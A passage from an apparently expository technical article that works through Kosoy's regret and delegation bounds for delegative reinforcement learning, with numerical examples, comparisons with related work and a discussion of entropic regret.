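To see how, suppose the three-action example also includes a hypothesis D, under which $b$ and $c$ both lead to ruin and the advisor always takes $a$. Suppose too that $a$ leads to the good state with probability 0.6 under D and 0.4 under B and C. If D is true, the advisor's behaviour is evidence for D, but the results of $a$ may, by chance, be evidence against it. With a threshold of 0.01, 14 consecutive moves to the ordinary state are enough to make the agent drop D, and the chance of such a run is at least one in 400,000. Only B and C are left, and they predict the same observations from then on. In each new interval, the agent proposes $b$ or $c$, the proposal fails,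 and the advisor takes $a$. The agent's belief never changes again, so it delegates forever.

Any positive chance of infinitely many delegations makes the expected number infinite. This is why the theorem limits the chance of a large count instead:

$$\frac1N\sum_{k}\Pr\nolimits_k[D>K]\;\le\;C\left(\eta N+\frac{\ln N}{K\eta}\left(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\right)\right).$$

Here $\Pr_k$ is the probability if hypothesis $k$ is true, $K$ is any number of delegations, and $C$ is a constant that Kosoy doesn't calculate. The term $\eta N$ covers the runs in which the agent drops the true hypothesis. The other term comes from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $K$ with probability at most its mean divided by $K$. The bound depends on the number of actions because the lemma requires $\varepsilon$ to be below $1/|A|$. If the advisor is sane for a larger $\varepsilon$, the lemma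 can still be applied with a smaller one, since an advisor who is sane for one value is sane for every smaller value.

With the earlier numbers, the chance of dropping the true hypothesis is at most 9%, and the chance of more than 60,000 delegations in the imaginary version is at most about 10%. The real agent therefore exceeds 60,000 delegations with probability at most about 19%. Raising $K$ to 6 million only reduces this bound to about 9.1%. Reducing it further requires a smaller threshold $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the chance of dropping the true hypothesis is at most 0.9%, but the limit on the average number of delegations rises to about 60,000, so the chance of exceeding 6 million is at most about 1.9%.

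Markov's inequality gives a loose bound, and the lemma supports a stronger result than Kosoy's statement. At any point in the imaginary run, the agent's remaining uncertainty is at most $\ln N$, so the expected number of further delegations is at most 6,000, however many it has already made. The chance of more than 12,000 further delegations is therefore at most one half, and each additional 12,000 halves the bound again. This bounds the chance of more than 60,000 delegations at about 3% instead of 10%, and of more than 120,000 at 0.1% instead of 5%. The 9% for dropping the true hypothesis is unchanged.

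All these probabilities are averages over the $N$ hypotheses. A guarantee that holds for each hypothesis separately is weaker by a factor of $N$, because all the failures could occur under a single hypothesis.

### From counts to rates

Kosoy makes $\eta$ proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, which gives the best regret bound. The upper bound on the average number of delegations is proportional to $1/\eta$, so it grows as $n^{1/4}$, and the bound on the delegation rate falls as $n^{-3/4}$. Ignoring factors that don't depend on $n$, the bound is 10 delegations for a horizon of 10,000 (one step in a thousand) and 100 for a horizon of 100 million (one step in a million).

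How firmly the agent keeps to this depends on the probability of failure that one accepts. With the tuned threshold, and again ignoring constants, the theorem becomes

$$\Pr[D>K]\;\lesssim\; n^{-1/4}+\frac{n^{1/4}}{K}.$$

If $K$ is 20 times $n^{1/4}$, the last term is 5% at any horizon. A user who wants the chance of failure to shrink as fast as the normalised regret, which is also of order $n^{-1/4}$, has to allow about $n^{1/2}$ delegations, a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. At $n = 10^8$, the limit is 10,000 delegations, or one step in 10,000, and the failure probability is about 2%. Allowing more than $n^{1/2}$ delegations hardly helps, because the chance of dropping the true hypothesis doesn't depend on $K$.

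Much of the gap between 100 and 10,000 comes from Markov's inequality. With the halving argument, 1,400 delegations would be enough at this horizon for the same failure probability. The required number would grow as $n^{1/4}\ln n$, so the delegation rate would be close to $n^{-3/4}$.

### Fewer delegations, more regret

The user can choose a larger threshold to save the advisor's time. The agent then drops hypotheses sooner and delegates less, but it is more likely to drop the true one and walk into a trap. Up to constants, and with a suitable planning interval for each threshold, the guarantees are:

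| Threshold $\eta$ | Average delegations | Delegation rate | Normalised regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | constant | $n^{-1}$ | constant | $n$ |
| $n^{-1/8}$ | $n^{1/8}$ | $n^{-7/8}$ | $n^{-1/8}$ | $n^{7/8}$ |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{1/4}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{3/4}$ |

The averages in the table apply to the imaginary version with the signal. In each row, multiplying the number of delegations by the normalised regret gives a constant, so halving one bound doubles the other. This trade-off holds only down to a threshold of $n^{-1/4}$, below which both bounds get worse.

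At $n = 10^8$, lowering the threshold from $n^{-1/8}$ to $n^{-1/4}$ raises the number of delegations from 10 to 100 and reduces the bound on total regret from 10 million to 1 million units of reward. The 90 extra delegations are worth it unless the advisor's time is extremely expensive.

With a fixed threshold, the number of delegations stays bounded as the horizon grows, but the chance of a fatal mistake can stay constant. When it does, as in the modified three-action example, normalised regret never goes to zero.

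The threshold and the planning interval are free parameters of the algorithm. In the post *Improved regret bound for DRL*, Kosoy chooses different values for them to get a regret bound that is better when there are many hypotheses but worse when recoverable errors lose a lot of reward. Changing the threshold also changes the delegation limit.

These trade-offs are between guarantees, and the agent can delegate much less than the guarantees allow. In the modified example with $\eta = 0.01$, the agent delegates at most 40 times before it drops a hypothesis, and about 7 times on average, while the formula allows about 1,800. With $\eta = 0.0001$, the maximum rises to 79, while the formula allows about 180,000. The count in this example grows with the logarithm of $1/\eta$, because each uninformative-looking choice by the advisor multiplies the odds by the same factor. The formula grows in proportion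 to $1/\eta$, because it combines the largest possible starting uncertainty with the smallest possible gain on every delegation. With two hypotheses, these can't occur together for long, because when one hypothesis has a probability of 1%, the agent has only 0.056 nats of uncertainty left.

### Why the agent can't simply keep delegating

If the advisor never enters a trap, an agent that always delegates never enters one either. Its regret can still be linear, as in Kosoy's bandit with a random advisor. With ten actions, one of which has a reward of 1 and the others 0, the agent's expected regret over $n$ steps is $0.9n$. The rewards it observes soon give it enough evidence to identify the best action, but it never uses this evidence because it always delegates.

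Kosoy's agent never delegates in this bandit, because every action passes the test. If it has ten hypotheses, each with a different best action, it makes on average at most 4.5 wrong guesses before it finds the right one. Each wrong guess wastes at most one planning interval. With an interval of 100 steps and a horizon of 100 million, the average loss is at most 450, compared with 90 million for permanent delegation.

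The advisor's choices in this bandit carry no information about which hypothesis is true, so the mutual information is zero. The lemma still holds because it covers only delegations that follow a failed test. An agent that delegated at other times, for instance whenever it was unsure which action was best, could keep delegating forever without reducing its uncertainty.

With the random advisor, delegating on a fixed share of steps, however small, gives linear regret for the same reason as delegating on every step. An agent that delegates 1% of the time forever loses at least $0.009n$. Sublinear regret in this bandit therefore requires a delegation rate that goes to zero. If the advisor is optimal, or if the agent is compared with the advisor, permanent delegation adds no regret, so a limit on delegations has to be a separate requirement. Plaut and colleagues, who compare the agent with its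 mentor, require both the average regret and the query rate to go to zero.

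## What adds up to the regret bound

Kosoy's agent can lose reward in four ways. It can drop the true hypothesis and then enter a trap, end a planning interval in a worse position than an optimal agent would, follow a false hypothesis, or delegate to an advisor who picks a poor action. Kosoy bounds each loss separately and adds the four bounds to get the regret bound.

### The inequality

The theorem assumes at least two hypotheses, with an $\varepsilon$-sane advisor under each. It also assumes that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 for the long-run optimal actions under every hypothesis to be optimal at $\gamma$ itself. For any discard threshold $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and any planning interval $T$, the agent's normalised regret, averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, is then at most

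$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\tau}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta}}+\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta^{2}}\left(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\right)\right).$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every problem. Regret can't be negative, so the regret under any single hypothesis is at most $N$ times this average.

| Term | Loss it covers | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta N$ | dropping the true hypothesis | smaller $\eta$ |
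| $\tau/T$ | starting an interval in a worse state | longer $T$ |
| $\sqrt{T\ln N/(n\eta)}$ | following a false hypothesis | larger $\eta$, shorter $T$ |
| $T\ln N\,(1/\varepsilon+\lvert A\rvert)/(n\eta^2)$ | delegating | larger $\eta$, shorter $T$ |

Neither $\eta N$ nor $\tau/T$ contains the horizon $n$, so the bound would never go to zero if the user kept $\eta$ and $T$ fixed as $n$ grew.

### An imaginary environment that reveals the truth

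Setting small probabilities to zero breaks two steps of the proof, because both need the agent's belief to be the exact posterior. The first step limits the total information the agent can gain to the $\ln N$ nats it lacked at the start. The second requires the agent to sample each hypothesis with exactly the probability that it is true.

Kosoy avoids this problem by reusing the imaginary environment from the count of delegations. In that environment, a signal at every step identifies the true hypothesis if that hypothesis's probability has fallen below $\eta$, and is blank otherwise.

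Suppose $\eta = 0.01$ and the agent's belief in three hypotheses is (0.6, 0.395, 0.005). If the last hypothesis were true, the signal would identify it. A blank signal therefore rules it out, and Bayes' rule gives (0.603, 0.397, 0), the same belief the agent gets by dropping the hypothesis and rescaling. With probability 0.005, the signal identifies the last hypothesis and the belief becomes (0, 0, 1).

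Nobody could build the imaginary environment, since whoever sent the signal would already have to know which hypothesis is true. It is useful because the true hypothesis always keeps a probability of at least $\eta$ there. The safety test therefore always covers the true hypothesis, and every action the agent or advisor takes is safe. Whenever the agent draws a new hypothesis, it also has at least an $\eta$ chance of drawing the true one.

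The bound for the imaginary environment carries over to the real one with an added term of $\eta N$. The real agent always acts as if the signal were blank, so its run differs from the imaginary one with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$, the limit on the chance of dropping the true hypothesis. Normalised utility lies between 0 and 1, so a difference in a fraction $p$ of runs changes expected utility by at most $p$. With 10 hypotheses and $\eta = 0.01$, the added term allows for a loss of 10% of all achievable reward, or 10 million units at $n = 10^8$.

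This term covers all the damage from unsafe actions. Kosoy assumes the worst case, in which an agent that drops the true hypothesis loses all the reward it could have earned in that run. The actual loss can be much smaller, and it is zero if the surviving hypotheses recommend the same actions as the true one.

### Losses carried from one interval to the next

Kosoy splits the regret in the imaginary environment by interval, using a series of hybrid agents. Hybrid $m$ behaves like the learning agent for the first $m$ intervals and optimally from then on. Hybrid 0 is optimal from the start, and the hybrids approach the learning agent as $m$ grows. The learning agent's regret is therefore the sum of the differences between each hybrid and the next.

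Two neighbouring hybrids act differently in only one interval, which they enter in the same state. One may collect more reward during the interval, and it may also end the interval in a better state. The harm from a trap would appear in the state at the end, because an agent could earn a normal reward for 99 steps and then, on the hundredth, permanently lose the chance of earning more.

Safe actions prevent this. If $a$ is a safe action in state $s$, then

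$$\mathbb{E}[V^0(\text{next state})]=Q^0(s,a)=V^0(s).$$

Long-run value therefore stays constant in expectation as long as the agent takes safe actions. This makes it a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The value can still change a lot in a single run. For example, the gamble between a reward of 1 forever and 0 forever starts at a long-run value of 0.5 and ends at 1 or 0. But the optimal policy also takes only safe actions, so both hybrids have the same expected long-run value when the interval ends.

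The remaining contribution to regret comes from the difference between long-run value $V^0(s)$ and value at the actual discount, $V(s,\gamma)$. A state's value changes with $\gamma$ at a rate of at most $\tau$, and $\gamma$ is $1/n$ away from 1, so the two values differ by at most $\tau/n$. (Strictly, each hypothesis has its own maximum rate, and $\tau$ is the average of these rates.) The hybrids' expected values at the end of the interval therefore differ by at most $2\tau/n$. About $n/T$ intervals matter at this discount, so the total is at most $2\tau/T$.

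The machine with the "stop" button shows that such losses occur. Suppose the agent ends every interval by pressing "stop" and then spends the first step of the next one restarting the machine. With $T = 100$, it loses one step in a hundred, or 1% of its reward. Since $\tau = 1$ for this machine, the bound allows 2%.

Constant long-run value is essential here. At $n = 10^8$ and $T = 100$, about a million intervals matter. If each interval lowered long-run value by a thousandth of the original amount, nothing would be left after a thousand intervals.

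### Following a false hypothesis

The rest of the regret is the reward the agent loses during an interval compared with optimal play from the same state. Kosoy separates the loss due to false hypotheses from the loss due to delegation by comparing both the learning agent and optimal play with a third agent. This informed agent behaves like the learning agent until the interval begins, then always draws the true hypothesis. It still runs the safety test and delegates when the test fails.

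The difference in reward between the informed agent and the learning agent comes from the learning agent drawing false hypotheses. To bound this difference, Kosoy adapts Russo and Van Roy's argument that if rewards depend on which hypothesis is true, the agent learns from them which one is true.

Let $p_j$ be the probability of hypothesis $j$ when the interval begins. Let $U_{kj}$ be the expected reward in the interval if $k$ is true and the agent follows $j$, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1. The average of $U_{kj}$ over the possible truths $k$ is $\bar U_j = \sum_k p_k U_{kj}$, which is what the agent expects to earn by following $j$. The informed agent always follows the truth, so on average it earns $\sum_j p_jU_{jj}$. The learning agent draws $j$ with the same probability $p_j$ but independently of the truth, so it earns $\sum_j p_j\bar U_j$. The gap between them is

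$$G=\sum_j p_j\,(U_{jj}-\bar U_j).$$

A large gap requires that, for some hypotheses $j$, the plan for $j$ earns much more when $j$ is true than it does on average. The rewards from following $j$ are then evidence about whether $j$ is true. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this precise. If two distributions of a reward between 0 and 1 have means that differ by $d$, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is at least $2d^2$. Averaged over the truth and the draw, the information $I$ that the agent gains in the interval is therefore at least

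$$2\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\,(U_{kj}-\bar U_j)^2\;\ge\;2\sum_j p_j^2\,(U_{jj}-\bar U_j)^2\;\ge\;2\eta\,G^2.$$

The first inequality comes from keeping only the cases in which the agent draws the true hypothesis. The second holds because every surviving hypothesis has probability at least $\eta$, so $p_j^2\ge\eta p_j$, and because the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

In the bandit with ten actions, one action pays 1 and the others pay 0, and the ten hypotheses about which one pays are equally likely. For simplicity, we assume the agent sticks to one action throughout the interval. The informed agent earns 1 and the learning agent earns 0.1 on average, a gap of 0.9. Each hypothesis has probability 0.1, so the learning agent must gain at least $2\times0.1\times0.9^2 = 0.162$ nats. It gains 0.325 nats by finding out whether its action pays.

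The total information that the agent gains over all intervals is at most $\ln N$. The gap can be large in a few intervals or small in many, and the total loss is greatest when the agent learns equally little in each. With about $n/T$ intervals, it then gains $T\ln N/n$ nats per interval, and the inequality $I\ge2\eta G^2$ gives

$$G\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2n\eta}}.$$

Kosoy's proof uses discounted weights for the intervals instead of counting them, but the result is the same. An interval corresponds to a single step in Russo and Van Roy's bandit problems, where the ratio of squared expected regret to information gained was at most half the number of actions. For an interval, the ratio is at most $1/(2\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, this limit is 50, the same as for a bandit with 100 actions.

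### The cost of delegating

The informed agent follows the true hypothesis, so it falls short of optimal play only because it sometimes delegates. An advisor's safe action may still lead to a different state from the one the optimal policy would have reached. The factor $T$ arises because Kosoy treats the whole interval as lost if it contains a delegation.

The learning agent delegates at most on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times on average. The informed agent might delegate more in a given interval, since following the true hypothesis may lead it to propose actions that fail the test more often. Kosoy uses the sampling step to relate the two agents' chances of delegating. The learning agent draws the true hypothesis with probability at least $\eta$, and when it does, it acts exactly as the informed agent does. The informed agent's chance of delegating in an interval is therefore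 at most $1/\eta$ times the learning agent's. For example, if the informed agent has a 30% chance and $\eta = 0.01$, the learning agent has at least a 0.3% chance.

Each delegation by the learning agent therefore adds up to $T/\eta$ steps' worth of reward to the bound on total regret. Multiplying this by the number of delegations and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac1n\cdot\frac{T}{\eta}\cdot O\!\left(\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}\right)=O\!\left(\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta^2\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

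As in the bound on delegations, the theorem has $1/\varepsilon+|A|$ in place of $1/\varepsilon$.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the corresponding term has $1/\eta$ instead of $1/\eta^2$. Kosoy applied the delegation limit directly to the informed agents in that version, but the limit covers one agent over one run, and each interval has a different informed agent. The 2019 proof fixes this gap, which adds the extra factor of $1/\eta$. The overall rate stayed the same because other terms were already as large.

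At $n = 10^8$, with $T = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the regret bound counts each delegation as 10,000 steps. The actual loss can be much smaller. In the example with a harmless action, an excellent one and a fatal one, a delegation reduces reward by 0.45 units on average.

### Choosing the threshold and the interval

A smaller threshold protects the truth but makes false hypotheses and delegations more expensive in the bound. A longer interval reduces the losses carried over but makes each false hypothesis and each delegation cost more. Kosoy balances these effects by letting $\eta$ fall as $n^{-1/4}$ and $T$ grow as $n^{1/4}$. Leaving out everything except the horizon, the terms become:

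- dropping the truth: $\eta = n^{-1/4}$;
- losses carried over: $1/T = n^{-1/4}$;
- false hypotheses: $\sqrt{T/(n\eta)} = \sqrt{n^{1/4}\,n^{1/4}/n} = n^{-1/4}$;
- delegations: $T/(n\eta^2) = n^{1/4}\,n^{1/2}/n = n^{-1/4}$.

Normalised regret is therefore at most of order $n^{-1/4}$, and total regret at most of order $n^{3/4}$. Choosing other powers of $n$ for $\eta$ and $T$ doesn't improve this bound. If $\eta$ and $1/T$ both fell faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the terms for false hypotheses and delegations would fall more slowly. Here each delegation adds $T/\eta = n^{1/2}$ steps to the bound, and about $n^{1/4}$ delegations bring the total to $n^{3/4}$.

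The rate is slow. To halve the bound on normalised regret, the horizon has to be 16 times as long.

The full choice also depends on the other quantities in the problem:

$$\eta=\left(\frac{\ln N\,(1/\varepsilon+|A|)(\tau+1)}{n\,N^2}\right)^{1/4},\qquad T\approx\left(\frac{n\,(\tau+1)^3}{N^2\ln N\,(1/\varepsilon+|A|)}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The formula for $T$ has to come out at 1 or more before rounding, so the theorem's tuned version also requires a minimum horizon.

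With 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\tau = 1$ and $n = 10^8$, the threshold is about 0.009 and the interval about 22 steps. Ignoring $C$, the terms of the bound are 0.091 for dropping the true hypothesis, 0.045 for losses carried over, 0.007 for false hypotheses and 0.091 for delegations. The term for false hypotheses, which covers ordinary learning by trying out hypotheses and finding some of them false, is only 3% of the total. Most of the bound comes from the danger of traps and the advice the agent needs to avoid them.

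Two steps in the proof are looser than they need to be. One is the bound on the regret from false hypotheses, where Kosoy uses the smallest possible probability, $\eta$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead, as Russo and Van Roy do, would replace $1/\eta$ with the number of hypotheses, $N$. This always improves the bound because $\eta$ must be below $1/N$.

The bound on the regret from each delegation can also be reduced. If $\tau$ now stands for its largest value under any hypothesis, a safe action loses at most about $2\tau+1$ steps of reward compared with an optimal one. Even counting the effect of a delegation on where the interval ends, the informed agent loses a small multiple of $\tau+1$ steps of reward per delegation, which is far less than $T$ for long intervals.

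Either change alone leaves the rate at $n^{3/4}$, because the term it doesn't affect is still of that order. With both changes, $\eta = n^{-1/3}$ and $T = n^{1/3}$ would reduce total regret to order $n^{2/3}$ for a fixed set of hypotheses. At $n = 10^8$, ignoring constants, that is about 215,000 units of reward instead of a million, though the limit on delegations would rise from 100 to about 460. Kosoy makes neither change, so the exponent 3/4 comes from Kosoy's proof, and the algorithm itself can do better.

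### Must the agent be able to revisit every state?

Michael Cohen raised a more basic objection in a comment on *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. The proof assumes "without loss of generality" that all states are reachable from the initial state, because one can discard the others. Cohen pointed out that this might leave only a single state, and said the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs.

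*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines an ergodic MDP as one in which a suitable policy can get from every state to every other with probability 1. In such an MDP every mistake is recoverable and there are no traps to avoid, so the theorem is of little interest there.

But the line in the proof only requires a path from the initial state to every other state, while ergodicity also requires a path back. In the two-state example, action $b$ leads from $s_1$ to the trap $s_2$, so the trap is reachable from the start and Kosoy keeps it. No action leads back to $s_1$, so the environment isn't ergodic, but the theorem still covers it.

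Discarding states that no sequence of actions can reach is harmless, because they can't affect the reward of any policy. If no action could ever take the agent out of its initial state, only that state would be left, and the agent would have nothing to learn.

The line comes from a later argument about corrupt states, not from the proof of the main regret bound. In that argument, Kosoy replaces all corrupt states with a single state that has no reward. The advisor's good behaviour is guaranteed there only in situations that can arise from the start, so Kosoy first removes the states that never arise.

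An agent that avoids traps can still make irreversible moves, so the objection can't be rescued by arguing that such an agent stays within an ergodic part of its environment. Suppose the agent can cross a bridge that collapses behind it, and the best achievable reward is the same on both sides. Crossing is safe in Kosoy's sense, even though the agent can never return. A safe gamble can even leave the agent permanently worse off, because the theorem requires only that safe actions preserve long-run value in expectation.

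Later authors agree that the result covers irreversible environments. Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers, one of them Kosoy's, that use outside help to get regret guarantees on reward when some states may be unreachable from others. Cohen and colleagues discuss Kosoy's theorem in a paper on the dangers of assuming ergodicity and do not repeat the objection. However, they describe the agent as taking an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there, which is stricter than Kosoy's actual test.

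Cohen had better grounds for his other comment on the 2017 post, which questioned Kosoy's claim that standard regret bounds in reinforcement learning apply only to episodes. The bound by Auer and colleagues applies without episodes as long as the environment has a finite diameter. In the 2019 paper, Kosoy wrote instead that most known bounds either are episodic or assume an environment without traps.

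## How the bound grows with hypotheses, mistakes and advisor skill

With the tuned threshold and planning interval, the theorem becomes a single formula. Kosoy states it as a corollary that holds for each hypothesis separately:

$$\text{normalised regret}\;\le\;C\,\Xi\,n^{-1/4},\qquad \Xi=\left(N^6\,\ln N\left(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\right)(\tau+1)\right)^{1/4}.$$

Regret falls only with the fourth root of the horizon, so the horizon needed for a given regret is proportional to $\Xi^4$, the whole expression inside the brackets. Take 10 hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a recoverable-error cost of $\tau = 10$ as a starting point:

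| Change | Regret bound grows by | Horizon needed grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hypotheses instead of 10 | 3.0 times | 83 times |
| $\tau = 20$ instead of 10 | 1.18 times | 1.9 times |
| $\varepsilon = 0.05$ instead of 0.1 | 1.16 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 actions instead of 2 | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |

The number of hypotheses, $N$, matters far more than anything else. Average regret over the hypotheses grows as $N^{1/2}$. More hypotheses mean more chances to drop the true one, so the tuned threshold has to fall as $N^{-1/2}$, which increases the other losses. The worst-case bound has another factor of $N$, so it grows as $N^{3/2}$. A user who believes the uniform prior needs only the average.

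The factor $\ln N$ hardly matters. Going from 10 hypotheses to a million raises it sixfold, which increases the regret bound by 57%.

The advisor's skill enters through $1/\varepsilon+|A|$, where the larger term dominates. With 100 actions, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.9 improves the regret bound by only 2%. The $1/\varepsilon$ term reflects a real need to delegate, since the agent in the three-action example had to delegate about $1/\varepsilon$ times before it learned anything. The $|A|$ term is probably an artefact. It comes from the case where the agent has dropped its hypothesis and has no proposal, which an agent that immediately drew a new hypothesis would avoid.

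Advisor skill has a larger effect on the number of delegations, whose bound grows as $(1/\varepsilon+|A|)^{3/4}$. With the tuned threshold, this bound also grows as $N^{1/2}$ on average, rather than just as $\ln N$.

In the corollary, the minimum horizon for the tuned parameters appears as a condition on the discount:

$$1-\gamma\;\le\;\frac{(\tau+1)^3}{N^2\ln N}\,\min\!\left(\varepsilon,\frac1{|A|}\right).$$

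In the starting example, the condition requires a horizon of about two steps. If $C$ is at least 1, the condition never matters, because whenever it fails the regret bound is above 1, and normalised regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

The theorem's requirement that $\gamma$ exceed the threshold $\gamma_M$ for every hypothesis is more serious. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps and then 0.5 per step forever, and another gives 0.51 per step forever. The second path is better in the long run, but an agent with a horizon below about 4,950 steps should take the first. $\Xi$ does not account for this, so the user has to work out the threshold for each hypothesis.

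### What a recoverable mistake costs

Kosoy relates the recoverable-error cost $\tau$ to the bias span, which appears in regret bounds for environments without traps. The bias span is the difference in total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst, when both lead to the same long-run average reward.

A bound on $\tau$ also follows from how quickly the environment settles down. If the agent follows the optimal policy, the probabilities of being in each state approach a steady pattern. Suppose that after $k$ steps their total variation distance from the pattern (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is at most $F\lambda^k$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the longest period of the pattern, which is 1 if the probabilities become constant and 2 if they alternate. Then for that environment

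$$\tau\;\le\;F\,\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}+P.$$

If each attempt to restart the machine that has the "stop" button succeeds with probability 0.1, the idle state has value $0.1\gamma/(1-0.9\gamma)$. Its derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is $0.1/(1-0.9\gamma)^2$, which approaches 10 as $\gamma$ goes to 1. So $\tau = 10$, which matches the ten steps a restart takes on average. The chance that the machine is still idle after $k$ attempts is $0.9^k$, so $F = 1$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $P = 1$. The formula gives $1.9/0.1 + 1 = 20$, twice the true value of $\tau$.

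The regret bound is not very sensitive to $\tau$. If a restart took 1,000 steps on average, the bound would be only about three times as large, because the tuned planning interval would be longer, giving the agent fewer chances to end an interval in a bad state. The horizon needed would be 91 times as long. In the bound by Auer and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in the diameter makes the horizon needed 10,000 times as long, though that bound has a much better rate.

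### A worked example

Take the starting values again, and set the unknown constant $C$ to 1. The expression in the brackets is

$$10^6\times 2.30\times 12\times 11 = 3.04\times10^8,$$

and its fourth root is about 132. The bound on normalised regret is therefore $132\,n^{-1/4}$. To bring it below 0.1, the horizon must be longer than $3\times10^{12}$ steps, which means that $1-\gamma$ must be below about $3\times10^{-13}$. At one action per second, that is 96,000 years. Below 300 million steps, or about ten years, the bound is above 1 and gives no information.

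The average over hypotheses is ten times lower, so it falls below 0.1 at 300 million steps.

At the longer horizon, the tuned threshold is 0.001 and the planning interval is 1,100 steps. On average, the agent delegates at most about 60,000 times, or once every 50 million steps. This takes under 17 hours of the advisor's time over 96,000 years.

Setting $C$ to 1 is also generous. The constants in the individual steps of Kosoy's proof put $C$ at about 5 in this example, and the horizon would then have to be some 600 times longer. Tightening the two loose steps in the proof, as described in the previous section, would help more than a better constant. Up to constants, the worst-case bound would become

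$$N^{5/3}\left(\frac{\ln N\,(1/\varepsilon+|A|)(\tau+1)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The exponent of $N$ is slightly higher, but regret falls faster as $n$ grows. If $\tau$ is 10 under every hypothesis, this reduces the horizon in the example to $3\times10^{10}$ steps, a hundredth of the original figure.

So the corollary is a result about rates. Even for ten hypotheses, it gives no useful guarantee at any horizon a physical machine could reach. The agent can learn much faster than the bound guarantees, as it did in the three-action example.

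### Does the "improved" bound improve anything?

Kosoy published two forum versions of this result, the "more precise" bound and then the "improved" one, and described the second as better in $N$ but worse in $\tau$. However, the more precise bound is for the worst hypothesis and the improved one is for the average, so comparing the formulas as printed makes the second look better by a factor of $N$.

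On equal terms, using the parameters each post gives for $\eta$ and $T$, the bounds on average normalised regret are:

| Bound | Average normalised regret, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| More precise | $N^{1/2}\,(\ln N)^{1/4}\,(1/\varepsilon+\lvert A\rvert)^{1/4}\,(\tau+1)^{1/4}\,n^{-1/4}$ |
| Improved | $N^{1/2}\,(\ln N)^{1/3}\,(1/\varepsilon+\lvert A\rvert)^{1/4}\,(\tau+1)^{1/3}\,n^{-1/4}$ |

The improved bound has no advantage in its dependence on $N$. For large $\tau$ or $N$, it is slightly worse than the more precise bound, by a factor of $((\tau+1)\ln N)^{1/12}$. In the worked example, it gives 17.3 and the more precise bound gives 13.2.

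In that post, Kosoy tightened the first of the two loose steps, the term for following false hypotheses. This improves the proof, but the term was already small. The change doesn't affect the sources of the factor $N^{1/2}$, which are dropping the true hypothesis, losses carried over between intervals, and delegation.

### Why a power of N is costly

Ten hypotheses are enough for a toy problem. An engineer who doesn't know the transition probabilities would have to cover them with a grid. Suppose there are five states and two actions, and in each of the ten state–action pairs a single unknown probability decides between two possible next states. With ten grid values for each probability, there are already $10^{10}$ hypotheses, before any uncertainty about the advisor. In general, $m$ grid values give

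$$N=m^{|S||A|}.$$

With the rest of the worked example unchanged, a worst-case regret of 0.1 requires a horizon of $3\times10^{67}$ steps, and an average regret of 0.1 requires $3\times10^{27}$. Yet the agent's initial uncertainty is only $\ln N = 23$ nats, ten times as much as with ten hypotheses.

Ordinary regret bounds avoid this explosion because they depend on the numbers of states and actions. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) gives an average regret of order $\kappa|S|\sqrt{|A|\,t}$ after $t$ steps without resets, up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is a time scale of the environment. With five states, two actions and $\kappa = 10$, average regret per step falls below 0.1 after about 500,000 steps. Such a bound can't cover the two-state example with swapped actions. Kosoy expected a bound in terms of states and actions to be possible for delegation too,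 but left it for future work.

### Entropy and dimension in place of a count

Kosoy next tried, in 2018, to replace $N$ with finer measures of what the agent has to learn. *Entropic Regret I*, the first in the series, argues that the delegation bound's finite list of hypotheses is too restrictive, while the usual alternative, allowing every transition matrix on a fixed set of states, is too coarse. An intelligent agent should favour simple patterns, and a bound should be better for an agent that does.

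The post uses the entropy $H$ of the prior and a quantity called the prediction dimension, $D$. For a class of deterministic environments, $D$ is the largest number of questions one can ask in a row about what happens when the agent takes a particular action in a particular state, where no answer follows from the earlier ones. $D$ is always less than $N$ and at most $|S||A|$.

$D$ can also be much smaller. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its neighbours' states and the agent's action. With two states per cell, three neighbours (counting the cell itself) and two actions, $D$ is at most 24 however long the row is, even though a row of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ states.

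The proof again uses the information the agent expects to gain from its next action. If this is small, most of the hypotheses the agent might draw must agree about the effects of most of the actions it might take. To make "most" precise, the proof removes hypotheses that disagree with the favoured prediction, one question at a time. Each round removes little probability, and there are at most $D$ rounds. The remaining hypotheses predict the same results, so an action that is best under one is just as good under another, and regret is small.

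For deterministic environments that reset at fixed intervals, this gives a normalised regret of order $\sqrt{TDH/n}$, where $T$ is the length of an interval. Without resets, the loss carried over between intervals adds about $(\tau+1)/T$. Balancing the two gives

$$\left(\frac{(\tau+1)\,D\,H}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

or total regret of order $n^{2/3}$. There are 9.8 million deterministic environments with five states, two actions and known rewards, but $D$ is at most 10 and $H$ is at most 16.1. With $\tau = 10$ and constants ignored, regret falls below 0.1 after 1.8 million steps. The delegation bound with the same number of hypotheses and the earlier advisor needs $2\times10^{21}$, even for the average.

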